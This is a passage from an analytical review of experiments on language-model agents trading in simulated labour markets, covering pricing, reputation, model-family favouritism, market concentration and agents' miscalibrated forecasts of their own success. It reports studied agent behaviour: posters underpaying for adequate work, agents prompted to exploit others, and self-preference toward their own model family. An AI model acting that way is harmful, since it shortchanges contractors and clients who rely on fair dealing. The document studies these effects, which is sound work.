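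Agents also traded in both directions with the same partners. In the GPT and DeepSeek families, 60% to 65% of trading links had a matching link the other way, against a stated random baseline of about 8%. That baseline looks too low. With 25 agents there are 600 possible poster–contractor pairs, and about 300 of them had traded by the end of a run, so a random link would have about a 50% chance of having a return link. The 8% figure is close to what one round of 50 contracts would give. If reciprocity was measured over the whole run, the excess over chance is small. Each run had about 650 trades, or just over two per active pair, which also suggests that most relationships were brief.

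The two versions of the paper differ on how the network developed. The April version reports that it became more concentrated. The July version reports that it became more connected and less concentrated, with the number of active pairs growing from about 30 in the first round to about 300. That count is a running total, which can only grow, so it cannot settle the question alone. Inequality in trading volume stayed roughly flat.

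Posters that paid a larger share of the agreed price tended to end up richer (correlation 0.44). Liu and colleagues conclude that the market eventually marginalises those who pay unfairly or judge poorly. This is plausible because contractors can see a poster's record before they bid. But payment behaviour accounts for only about 19% of the variation in wealth, and model family could influence both payment and wealth. Agents from a family with good commercial judgement and cheap tokens might grow rich and also happen to pay well. To separate the causes, researchers could hide poster records and see whether generous payers still did better.

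### What happens when agents can see each other's model family

Disclosing which model each agent runs on had the largest effect of any rule change in Diagon. Trades between different model families fell from 86% of all trades to 67%, with no overall improvement in quality or wealth. Platforms might reasonably disclose this information in the hope of making the market more accountable.

If agents paired at random, 83% of trades would be between families, because 20 of an agent's 24 possible partners belong to other families. The baseline figure of 86% is close to this, so it is not evidence that agents sought out partners with different strengths. In the 48-round extension the share was about 80%, slightly below chance. When agents could see each other's families, same-family trades rose to 33%, twice the 17% expected at random. A contractor from the poster's own family was then about 2.5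 times as likely to get a contract as one from another family.

The preference had little basis in ability, because the workers all ran on Claude models. The design also limited the harm the preference could do. Each family had one agent for each skill, so a poster could find four of the five skills in its own family. In a real market, one developer's models might be clearly better at coding and another's at analysis, and avoiding outsiders would then do more harm. The baseline may not have fully hidden model families, because a free look-up command returned an "agent type" along with an agent's reputation. If that meant its model family, agents in the baseline could look it up, and the experiment measured the effect of showing it to them without their having to ask.

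Other experiments support the result. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models from seven developers pass parts of a task to one another. Several models chose their own developer's models 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as expected from the mix of models available, though others showed no preference or the opposite one. Diagon's doubling is within that range. When models could look up each other's test results, the share of delegations that went to the best model for the skill rose from 14.2% to 29.5%, but the quality of the finished tasks hardly changed.

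Agents can divide into groups by family label even when the labels don't reflect any real difference between them. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) placed 9 to 25 agents from up to five families in cooperative games. In one, the agents exchanged messages and voted until at least three-quarters of them agreed on a leader. They gained nothing by supporting their own family. When labels were visible, agents mostly reached agreement with others that had the same label, even when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours such as teal and coral. This pattern appeared in all 24 experiments with family labels and in none of the 12 without them. Labelled groups used 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% for unlabelled groups. These groups had to reach a joint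 decision, whereas a trade needs only two willing agents, so the extra token use and lower success rate may not carry over to a market.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, suggest a possible mechanism. They asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when told it was Gemini. When it wasn't told an identity, it had no clear preference. An agent's preference for a model family may therefore depend on a line in its instructions. All of Diagon's agents run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whatever their underlying model, so the tool could partly influence which AI system they identify as.

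Family labels also affect how much agents trust one another's answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given. Models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 16.4% when they were labelled as the model's own family and 6.9% when they were labelled as another family. Only the drop for the other family was statistically significant. When the models reasoned step by step, the effects of group identity mostly disappeared. This is some reason to expect less favouritism from agents with more time to think, although Diagon's traders also deliberated over their choices and still favoured their own family.

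The clearest counter-evidence comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which eight models ranked answers to 200 medical questions, once with the names of the models that wrote them and once without. The judges favoured their own answers in both conditions, but the bias was about 8% smaller when they could see the names. Most of the bias seems to come from recognisable features such as style and formatting. Hiding identity may therefore prevent favouritism in hiring without making evaluation fair. There is also a hint of favouritism in Diagon's baseline, where the odds of underpayment for work of equal quality were about a third lower when poster and contractor belonged to the same model family, although the difference was not significant for adequate work alone.

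### Honest instructions, adversarial instructions and faster turnover

The researchers also changed the agents' instructions, telling them to be honest, collaborative or adversarial. The adversarial prompt encouraged them to exploit every opportunity to make money. A revision between the April and July versions reports the share of underpaid trades over three runs of each condition:

| Condition | Underpaid trades |
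|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.1% |
| Collaborative instructions | 39.1% |
| Honest instructions | 41.6% |
| Adversarial instructions | 43.2% |
| Model family visible | 44.2% |
| Faster replacement | 45.6% |
| One model family only | 46.0% |

The April version of Diagon claimed fairly firmly that honesty instructions increase disputes, its term then for underpayment. The effect was only borderline in the three-run revision, and by July the paper concluded only that neither honest nor collaborative instructions consistently reduce underpayment. Even if the increase is real, it doesn't necessarily mean the honesty instructions backfired. Posters in the baseline paid almost the full price for about a quarter of failed work, so an honest poster might underpay more often because it stopped approving bad results. The share of adequate work that was underpaid would be a better measure of honesty than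 total underpayment.

The adversarial instructions raised underpayment by about four percentage points, a modest increase for agents told to exploit others. The guaranteed half payment limited what they could take, and a poor payment record could have deterred future contractors. In the July version, these instructions also coincided with less trade between families. To test whether such effects depended on the exact wording, the researchers repeated 500 payment decisions with paraphrased prompts. The agents made the same choice between full payment and underpayment 82% to 84% of the time.

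Faster replacement did more damage, substantially reducing both quality and wealth. It removed three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate, so over 24 rounds it could replace 24 agents in a market of 25. Several things change at once. Agents have less time to benefit from a good reputation, the market fills with newcomers that have no record, and successful families crowd out the others. The high underpayment in the market with only one family suggests that the loss of variety could matter by itself. Lower quality would also justify more underpayment, so the 45.6% underpayment figure does not show that posters became less fair. Researchers could isolate the role of reputation by letting each copy inherit its parent's record while keeping the replacement rate the same.

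### How far the revisions improved the evidence

The April version used one seed for each rule change, and the next revision used three. The July version states that each experiment has ten, but its main figures are identical to those from three runs, including the 1.58 surplus ratio, both Gini coefficients, the 14% underpayment of adequate work and the correlation between payment and wealth. Seven more runs would almost certainly have changed at least some of these figures, so the published averages probably still come from three runs and are less reliable than averages from ten would be.

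Results for individual model families changed even more between versions. In the April version, Claude and GPT agents had the highest typical bids, at about $4 to $5, and DeepSeek had the lowest, at $2.50. In the three-run revision, Gemini had the highest, at about $7.50, and Claude and DeepSeek had the lowest, with Claude at about $2.50. Coding tasks drew slightly higher bids than other work in the April version but the lowest average bids in the revision. Both versions list the same models and number of baseline trades, so new models cannot explain the reversals. Neither ranking is a reliable basis for choosing a trading agent's model.

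## AI-Work: a simulated gig platform for pricing, training and concentration

Unlike Diagon, AI-Work uses simulated tasks, so a contractor's hidden skill number determines the quality of its work. Chiu and colleagues ran markets of up to 128 language-model agents, all of them contractors. The platform stands in for the clients, choosing contractors by a fixed formula and measuring quality without error. This design shows how agents set prices, when they invest in skills and how unequal their earnings become, but it cannot show clients misjudging work or contractors skimping on it.

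### Bidding or training

The standard market has four types of task with four jobs each, at budgets of about $10, $8, $6 and $4. Each job has an 80% chance of appearing in a given round, so the average round offers about 13 jobs worth $90 in total. In each round, every agent either bids on up to five jobs, listed in order of preference, or trains in one skill instead. It can win up to three jobs a round. Doing a job costs nothing, so the contractor keeps the whole payment. A run lasts 100 rounds.

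All agents start with a skill of 0.4 out of 1 in each type of task. Each round of training closes a tenth of the gap to 1, so skill rises to 0.46 after one round and 0.79 after ten. Each job an agent does also has a 10% chance of improving its skill. The quality of an agent's work equals its skill, give or take a random error of about 5%.

Agents never see anyone's skill number, including their own. They see which agents won which jobs over the last ten rounds, the winners' reputations, a leaderboard of total earnings, and their own reasoning from the previous round. Rivals' bids are meant to be secret, but agents can infer some of them from the leaderboard. If an agent noted a rival's earlier total and the rival has won only one job since, the increase equals the rival's bid.

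Agents face only a partial trade-off between earning and learning, because an agent that bids and wins nothing automatically gets a full round of training in the skill that its first-choice job needs. An agent that wants to train in coding could therefore bid a very high price for a coding job and either get the training or be paid that price, since the published procedure sets no upper limit on bids. The agents' instructions only hint at this automatic training. It complicates every training figure below, because the reported rates seem to count only rounds in which agents chose to train. For example, Llama 4 Maverick lost most of its bids, yet its training rate is 0%.

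### How the platform chooses a contractor

The platform gives each bid a score that combines reputation and price:

U = q^(1−w) · x^(−w)

Here q is the agent's reputation for that type of task, from 0 to 1, and x is its bid as a share of the job's budget. The weight on price, w, is normally 0.4.

Suppose a job has a budget of $10. Agent A has a reputation of 0.8 and bids $9, while agent B has a reputation of 0.6 and bids $6. A scores 0.8^0.6 × 0.9^(−0.4) = 0.912, and B scores 0.6^0.6 × 0.6^(−0.4) = 0.903. B narrowly loses even though it is a third cheaper, and would have to bid about $5.85 to tie. With these weights, the bid an agent needs to tie is its rival's bid multiplied by (agent's reputation / rival's reputation)^1.5, so an agent with a 25% lower reputation must bid 35% less. If clients cared mainly about price, with the price weight w at 0.9, B could tie with a bid of $8.72.

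The platform then adds a little randomness to represent clients' individual tastes. With the usual amount, A would rank above B about 63% of the time. If the gap between their scores grew to 0.05, A would rank first about 95% of the time.

The platform assigns jobs using the Gale–Shapley procedure, a standard method for pairing two groups according to their preferences. It first offers each job to that job's highest-ranked bidder. An agent that receives a fourth offer keeps the three jobs it ranked highest, and the platform offers the other job to the next-ranked bidder.

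### How reputation rises and falls

For every agent and type of task, the platform keeps a total of good results, r, and a total of bad results, s. When a new quality score y arrives, the platform multiplies both totals by a forgetting factor λ, then adds y to r and 1 − y to s. Reputation is then:

R = (r + a) / (r + s + 1)

The term a is the average of the last five scores that any agents earned on that type of task. The forgetting factor is normally 0.5, so each new score halves the weight of all earlier ones.

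When the forgetting factor a is 0.5, an agent that has scored 0.8 on many jobs has a reputation of 0.70. One complete failure would cut that to 0.43, and the agent would have to halve its price to keep the same score in the bidding. Three more jobs at 0.8 would bring its reputation back to 0.67. With a forgetting factor of 0.85, the same failure would lower its reputation only from 0.76 to 0.66. Fast forgetting lets clients notice a change in ability quickly but makes one bad job very damaging. The main experiments don't test that danger, because quality always stays close to skill and complete failures do not happen.

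A newcomer has no results, so its reputation equals the average a, a much better start than the zero newcomers get in Diagon. Training also changes reputation, because the platform publishes the agent's exact new skill as a test score. Chiu and colleagues included this to imitate developers who announce better benchmark results after an upgrade. Results and test scores are both so accurate that reputation soon reveals true skill, which makes adverse selection quite weak in AI-Work.

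### Showing past prices

Bids are normally sealed. In the alternative, which Chiu and colleagues call open bidding, the platform reveals the winning prices from the previous round. They compared the two rules in the standard market and in nine variants with different scoring, reputation, training or matching rules, using five seeds for each. These are the averages across all ten markets, with winning bids as a share of the job's budget:

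| | Prices hidden | Past winning prices shown |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid, first 10 rounds | 82% | 84% |
| Winning bid, last 10 rounds | 71% | 61% |
| Winning bid, whole run | 81% | 78% |
| Rounds spent training, last 10 rounds | 19.7% | 18.0% |

Winning bids late in the simulation were lower when prices were shown than when they were hidden. This happened in all ten markets, so it is one of AI-Work's most reliable results. Prices also fell when hidden, but by less, perhaps because losing a job suggests to an agent that it asked too much.

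A $10 job in AI-Work still paid about $6 at the end of the simulation, which is surprisingly high. Work costs the contractors nothing, so textbook competition between equally reputable contractors would push bids almost to zero. Differences in reputation protect some of the margin, and 100 rounds may be too few for prices to settle. Language models may also undercut each other less aggressively than the theory assumes.

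Chiu and colleagues also report that agents train less when prices are visible, because price competition makes skill less worthwhile. Results from the ten markets give little support for this. With visible prices, late training fell in five markets, stayed the same in two and rose in three, including the standard market, where it went from 14.4% to 21.4%. Over whole runs, training averaged 19.3% with hidden prices and 19.4% with visible ones.

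Research on human freelancers doesn't settle whether open auctions depress wages. Chiu and colleagues cite *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Hong, Wang and Pavlou, 2016) as evidence that they do. That study compared 71,437 open auctions with 7,499 sealed ones on a freelance platform and found that open auctions drew fewer bids but left buyers $10.87 better off on average. Hong and colleagues attribute the gain to freelancers learning from each other's bids how much a job is likely to cost them. This cannot happen in AI-Work, where jobs cost the agents nothing.

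*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect on prices when a large platform abruptly made all its auctions sealed. Freelancers bid lower and sooner. In open auctions, many had waited to see rivals' bids, or had started high and come down later. AI-Work's agents cannot wait, because they all bid at once.

"Open" also means different things in these studies. The freelancers could see rivals' bids on a job that was still available. In AI-Work, agents see what earlier winners charged, which the platform that Gao and colleagues studied published under both formats. AI-Work therefore suggests that publishing past prices lowers agents' prices, but it provides no evidence about the effect of showing live bids.

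### Paying for performance

AI-Work normally pays the contractor its full bid, regardless of quality. Under performance pay, the platform multiplies the bid by the quality score, so an agent that bids $8 and scores 0.6 receives $4.80. Chiu and colleagues tested this change in the same ten markets. Client utility, a measure of how well clients do from their purchases, rose in every market, and the average went from 0.31 to 0.66.

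Performance pay was expected to work by encouraging agents to improve their skills, but the agents barely trained more. The share of late rounds spent training rose from 19.7% to 21.1%, and it increased in only four of the ten markets. In one variant with a different scoring formula, late training fell from 20.8% to 16.7%, but client utility still rose from 0.28 to 0.65.

A simpler explanation is that clients paid less for mediocre work. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, describes its utility measures loosely, but one of them is quality minus wages. On such a measure, the client in the example gains $3.20 from performance pay even if the contractor does the same job. Much of the reported gain may therefore be a transfer from contractors to clients, like the underpayments in Diagon. Contractors could ask for higher prices to make up for it, but the scoring formula would penalise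 them.

Performance pay also needs an accurate judge. AI-Work's platform has the true score, but if posters as fallible as Diagon's judged the work, good contractors could lose pay because of the posters' mistakes.

### Eight models in one market

Chiu and colleagues then put eight language models in one market with two simple programs. The "specialist" program follows a fixed order of jobs and bids 90% of the budget. The "greedy" program bids 80% on the jobs with the highest budgets. The results are averages over ten runs:

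| Agent | Share of earnings | Winning bid (share of budget) | Win rate | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 59% | 2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 78% | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | 47% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 53% | 13% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 79% | 45% | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 76% | 50% | 12% |
| Specialist program | 7.1% | 91% | 34% | 21% |
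| Greedy program | 5.2% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 19% | 0% |

The models reached similar earnings in different ways. GPT-OSS-120B won almost every job it could handle by charging little more than half the budget, while Qwen charged 87% of the budget and won about half as often. The three weakest agents preferred the most valuable jobs, with first choices that had an average budget of at least $9.50, compared with $7.00 to $8.80 for the others, so they probably faced the toughest competition.

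GPT-OSS-120B's lead over GPT-5 depends on agents not paying for the tokens they use. It earned $727 per run against GPT-5's $703, but because it charged less, it had to do roughly 40% more work, measured by the jobs' budgets. If both agents kept the same bids and tokens cost more than about 6% of each job's budget, GPT-5 would make more profit. A market that charged for computing might therefore reward a very different pricing strategy.

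The ranking is also statistically uncertain. GPT-5's average earnings have a 95% confidence interval of about ±$332, and even DeepSeek's interval overlaps with those of the leaders. The two versions of the paper report identical results for this experiment but different settings, including a forgetting factor of 0.85 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so it is unclear which reputation rule produced these figures. All eight models date from 2025, so the table is more useful for the range of strategies it shows than for choosing an agent.

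### Whether a few agents take most of the work

In the December 2025 version, Chiu and colleagues named rapid monopolisation as a possible trend in AI labour markets, reasoning that a successful agent can take on many jobs at once, build an overwhelming reputation and leave clients with no reason to try anyone else. In the version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they make the more modest claim that taking on many jobs at once increases concentration and that a variety of tasks reduces it.

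The main evidence comes from markets of 100 agents that act at random. Chiu and colleagues used the same kind of agents to check AI-Work against two patterns in real economies. With one type of task, the Gini coefficient was 0.70, as it would be if 30 agents shared all the work equally and the other 70 had none. This is very unequal, but far from a monopoly. With 64 types, the coefficient was 0.24, because agents could build separate reputations in different niches. If the number of jobs grew along with the number of types, the extra work would also explain some of the improvement.

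In a separate test, the researchers raised the number of jobs an agent could do at once from one to eight. Inequality rose sharply when there were few types of task, and much less when there were many. The random agents don't act strategically, so this effect comes from the market rules alone. Early success improves an agent's reputation, which wins it more jobs, and a higher job limit lets it accept them.

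Markets of language models show a weaker version of the same pattern. Half of the agents in these markets used a special prompt for strategic reasoning, and each result is an average over five seeds:

| Agents | Types of task | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.57 |

Increasing the number of task types from four to 16 lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.13 with 32 agents and by 0.09 with 64. The effect of adding agents is harder to judge, because the highest possible Gini coefficient rises with their number. It is 0.875 for 8 agents and 0.97 for 32, and the measured values are 57% of the maximum in both cases. The increase in the coefficient between 8 and 32 agents therefore does not show a real rise in inequality, though inequality was higher with 64.

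The standard market cannot produce a monopoly, because an agent can do only three of the about 13 jobs in a round and so can never do much more than a quarter of the work on average. GPT-OSS-120B was close to this limit and might have taken a far larger share if it had been allowed more jobs. In the conference's summary for general readers, Chiu and colleagues nevertheless write that a few agents tend to capture most of the work, and that this inequality is far more extreme than among human workers. The paper does not compare its results with human earnings, so the experiments do not support the second claim.

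AI-Work may also understate concentration because its agents have to learn each skill separately, which makes niches easy to defend. A new language model usually improves at many kinds of work at once, so one strong model could lead in most categories, and a platform could not prevent this by adding more categories. However, AI-Work may overstate concentration because its set of agents is fixed. In a real market, rivals could enter or copy a successful approach, which would limit how long one agent stayed ahead. As another remedy, the December version suggested that the platform give agents with weaker reputations a better chance of winning jobs. This would increase competition, but clients would sometimes get worse work.

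### A prompt for strategic reasoning

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), an earlier theoretical paper from the same group, argued that agents in labour markets need two kinds of reasoning. Metacognition is an agent's reasoning about itself, such as judging its own abilities and strategies, and strategic reasoning is its reasoning about the world around it. Chiu and colleagues applied this idea by prompting agents to assess their own skills, work out what their rivals are doing, and plan beyond the current round.

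The strategic prompt was tested against two common alternatives, with GPT-5 running all the agents. One was just an instruction to think step by step. The other, ReAct, was an instruction to organise reasoning into thoughts, observations and actions. Agents with the strategic prompt captured 14.3% of earnings on average, compared with 9.7% for step-by-step agents and 9.3% for ReAct agents.

Their winning bids averaged 82% of the budget, against 77% for the step-by-step agents, so they did not win by being cheaper. They also trained about half as often. They specialised more and aimed for slightly less valuable jobs, which suggests that they were better at finding work with little competition.

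Differences in the agents' prompts may have confounded this comparison. In the December version, the strategic agents are told that poor work brings only partial payment, while the other agents are promised full payment. The ICML version reports the same results but describes identical instructions for all agents. If the researchers used the December prompts, the agents differed in what they were told about payment as well as in their style of reasoning.

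Later experiments provide better evidence, because they changed only the reasoning part of the prompt. In one, the full strategic prompt earned each agent an average market share of 7.9%. A version with the three headings but little detail earned 6.2%, a version with the market advice but no headings earned 5.0%, and the step-by-step prompt earned 4.3%. Another experiment compared the strategic prompt with four prompts of about the same length that divided the reasoning differently:

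| Prompt | Average market share |
|---|---|
| Strategic prompt | 6.1% |
| Two other prompts about the market | 3.8% and 4.7% |
| Step by step | 3.6% |
| Two prompts with general reasoning advice | 2.4% and 3.3% |

Length alone therefore does not explain the advantage. The general prompts, which asked about things like the clarity of the agent's argument, did worse than telling the agent to think step by step.

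An agent with the strategic prompt gains market share only because others lose it, so the benefit should shrink as more agents adopt the prompt. No experiment tested a market made up only of strategic agents. In markets split evenly between strategic and step-by-step agents, the strategic agents earned 2.05 times as much as the others with 8 agents in the market, 1.22 times with 64 and 1.75 times with 128. With only five seeds, the size of this advantage is uncertain.

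### How the strategic agents responded to change

Chiu and colleagues also changed the market during a run. In one experiment, type A jobs paid about $10 and type B jobs about $1 until round 30, when the pay rates swapped. Strategic agents raised the share of their bids going to B by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for ReAct agents. But ReAct agents shifted their training towards B by 62 points, compared with 20 for strategic agents.

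Both shifts in bidding look small given that the jobs suddenly paid ten times as much. The December version describes agents that tried the newly valuable jobs, lost and went back to their old speciality. Going back may have been sensible, because the market had at most three jobs of each type per round and one strong agent could take all the valuable ones.

In another experiment, the market went through three recessions of ten rounds each. Budgets fell to $1 and most jobs disappeared, which cut the money on offer from about $90 a round to $1.60. Strategic agents chose to train in 9% of normal rounds and 25% of recession rounds, while the share for ReAct agents rose from 2% to 14%. The confidence intervals are wide, but the direction makes sense because agents give up little income by training in a recession. They still had little reason to choose training over bidding, since most bidders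 won nothing and received free training anyway.

The strategic agents also responded more to what clients wanted. When the weight on price rose from 0.1 to 0.9, they lowered their late bids by 33%, while ReAct agents lowered theirs by 26%.

### Which part of the prompt matters most

To separate the effects of the prompt's three parts, Chiu and colleagues gave different agents every combination of them and had the agents compete in ten markets. Agents with all three had an average market share of 18%, and agents with none had 8%. Self-assessment added 4.6 percentage points of market share, modelling rivals added 3.0 and planning added 2.7.

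All three effects are statistically significant in the ICML version, whereas the December version found that planning made little or no difference. The analysis treats each ten-round period as an independent observation, although an agent that is ahead in one period is likely to stay ahead in the next. This probably overstates the statistical significance, and the gap between the effects of modelling rivals and planning is too small to mean much.

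Self-assessment also had the strongest link to earnings when Chiu and colleagues studied the agents' written reasoning. In the December version, another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 6, and its ratings correlated with earnings at 0.74 for self-assessment, 0.70 for planning and 0.64 for awareness of rivals. Stronger models could both earn more and write more convincing explanations, so the ICML version compares each model only with itself and treats the ratings as supporting evidence.

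Self-assessment is unusually easy in AI-Work, however, because an agent's public reputation closely tracks its true skill and every job of the same type requires the same skill. An agent bidding on real programming work has to judge whether it can fix a particular bug and how many tokens the attempt will use, and its average rating is a much weaker guide to either.

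## Whether agents can estimate the cost and success of their own work

A bid is informative only if the bidder has some idea of what the job will cost and whether it will succeed. Both were easy to estimate in AI-Work, where work cost nothing and every job of a given type needed the same skill. On real coding tasks, agents' estimates are often inaccurate enough that work goes to the wrong contractor.

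### How a bad estimate wins the job

Suppose the poster pays only if the work succeeds. A contractor that spends c on an attempt and succeeds with probability p breaks even at a price of c/p. Agent A spends $2 and succeeds half the time, so it needs $4. Agent B also spends $2 but succeeds 70% of the time, so it needs only $2.86 and should get the job. But if A believes its chance is 90%, it bids $2.22 and wins. It then collects $2.22 half the time, or $1.11 on average, so it loses an average of 89 cents a job.

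The poster loses too, even though it pays less for each success. If a finished job is worth $10, the poster gains $5.00 on average by hiring B at $2.86, but only $3.89 by hiring A at $2.22. A's mistake therefore costs A and the poster a combined $2 a job.

This is another form of the winner's curse, caused by misjudging the chance of success rather than the token bill. It can happen even when agents' estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic bidder tends to win. A careful bidder would lower its estimate of success before bidding, and by more when it has more rivals. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes how hard people find this adjustment. In one experiment, groups of six or seven bidders lost 88 cents per auction where theory predicted a profit of $4.68. In another, construction managers, whose firms regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students.

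Language models have also shown the winner's curse. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five mostly older models. Like people, all five suffered more from the curse when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest. But those models were estimating the value of an object, whereas a contractor has to estimate a probability. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) reports that people bid more cautiously when the unknown is a probability, which weakens the curse. It is not yet known whether language models do the same.

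When bidders correct for the winner's curse, the poster can end up with lower-quality work if good work costs more to produce. According to *Winner's Curse Corrections Magnify Adverse Selection*, suppliers with higher costs rationally make larger corrections, so low-cost suppliers win even more often.

### What MarketBench measured

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to forecast their own performance on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source Python projects. Each model read the problem description and the commands that would test the repair. It then stated its probability of solving the task in one attempt and the total tokens it expected to use. The researchers compared these forecasts with actual runs:

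| Model | Forecast success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
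| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models were about equally capable, but their confidence varied widely. Gemini was overconfident and the GPT models were underconfident. Only the two Claude models forecast better than a baseline that predicted the average success rate for every task, and the difference was small.

All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. The size of the typical error is unclear, because the main text puts the median forecast at 2% of actual use and the appendix puts it at 19%. The averages in the table fit 19% better. Part of the error may also come from the published prompt, which doesn't mention that the models could run tests and revise their code over many turns. A forecast of 2,600 tokens would be reasonable for a single written reply.

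Fradkin and Krishnan then turned each forecast into a bid. They added a $2 penalty for failure, which changes the break-even price to (token cost + $2 × (1 − p))/p. Each model bid alone against a hidden price drawn at random between $0 and $1. It got the job at that price if its bid was lower, so it had no reason to bid anything but its break-even price.

Small differences in confidence had large effects under this rule. Ignoring token costs, a model must forecast a chance of success above two-thirds to bid less than $1. GPT-5.2's average forecast of 63% implies a bid of $1.16, so it won almost nothing and earned 0.6 cents per task. With full information about which tasks it would solve, it could have earned 38.5 cents. Five of the six models earned 8 cents or less, compared with 23 to 39 cents under full information.

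Gemini was the exception, but its reported profit of 30 cents per task looks too high. It won 85% of its auctions and failed 19% of the tasks, and its forecasts were too poor to help it avoid the tasks it would fail. Penalties should therefore have taken about 33 of the roughly 39 cents per task it earned from successes. The reported profit is close to what the simulation would produce if it credited each success with the gap between price and bid and charged nothing for failures. If that is what happened, overconfidence was much less profitable than reported.

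### Whether past records help

The researchers also gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate, its usual confidence and how far it tended to underestimate tokens. The average forecast of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true rate of 79.0%. But the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than predicting the average success rate for every task, and average auction profit hardly changed, going from 8.5 cents to 8.2. The summary corrected the models' overall confidence but did little to help them predict which tasks they would fail. A market needs those predictions most, because a platform can calculate an agent's average success rate from its record without asking for a bid.

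A live trial on 50 of the tasks suggests the same. Six models bidding for the work solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone. In a repeat run they solved only 23, partly because Gemini bid aggressively and won tasks better suited to other models. The group solved 27 when a single model assigned the work without bidding, and 28 when bidders had access to their own records. Since two identical runs differed by six tasks, the trial can't show which method is best.

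### Harder tasks and newer models

Forecasts are much worse on harder work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require larger changes to the code. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of them, but its average forecast before starting was 99%. If each attempt cost $1 and only successes were paid, a break-even bid based on that forecast would be $1.01, but the model would need $4.55. Claude Opus 4.5, which was slightly underconfident in MarketBench, succeeded on 27% of these tasks but estimated its chance of success at 61% even after reviewing the finished work. The two studies asked their questions differently, but together they suggest that agents lower their confidence far too little when tasks are harder.

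In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts and earned much more, mainly because they became more cautious. They barely improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost everything and made no profit.

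Token costs are just as difficult to predict. Even when Bai and colleagues let agents inspect the software project before forecasting, the correlation between predicted and actual token use was no higher than 0.39. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also used 32% as many tokens on its forecast as on the job, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6%. At Claude's rate, five bidders would together use 1.6 times as many tokens as the job before anyone started work.

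The more recent *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) covers six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Agents gave ranges meant to contain their token use 90% of the time, but the ranges they gave at the start of a task contained it only 52.7% of the time. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4's forecasts at various points in a job had errors only 6% smaller, on average, than those from using the median token use of past jobs.

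Successive Claude models became less overconfident in Barkan and colleagues' tests and better at predicting their token use in Bai and colleagues' tests. But Barkan and colleagues found no such trend among GPT or Llama models, and the predicted ranges for token use in *TokenCast* were still far too narrow. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so they may understate what agents can now do.

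Clearer task descriptions might also help. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents overestimated their scores on average, and that giving them more information reduced both this error and the cost of the work.

### Pricing from track records

A platform can judge a contractor by its record instead of its claims. In the opening example, a platform that knows the true success rates can calculate that B's higher bid is worth $1.11 more to the poster. Fradkin and Krishnan propose an auction that would score each bidder on price, past forecasting accuracy, reputation for similar work and how often independent checkers accepted its results.

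Such a score is least reliable for newcomers, and an old record may mislead if the owner switches the agent to a different model. The platform also needs to separate skill from price. Some model families bid lower than others in Diagon, but the platform can't tell from a low bid alone whether an agent is efficient or overconfident. If the platform can predict success well enough without the bidders' help, it may do just as well to assign the work itself.

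### Deposits

A contractor could instead put down a deposit that the poster keeps if the work fails. This doesn't send the job to the right agent, at least at first. With a $2 deposit, B has to raise its bid from $2.86 to $3.71 to break even, but A expects to lose the deposit only 10% of the time, so it raises its bid from $2.22 to $2.44. A still wins the job, and its average loss doubles to $1.78.

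The deposit does protect the poster, whose average gain is now $4.78, close to the $5.00 it would get from B. The deposit also gives A's owner a stronger reason to correct the agent or withdraw it. But deposits can drive away capable agents that underestimate themselves, as the $2 penalty did to GPT-5.2 in MarketBench.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

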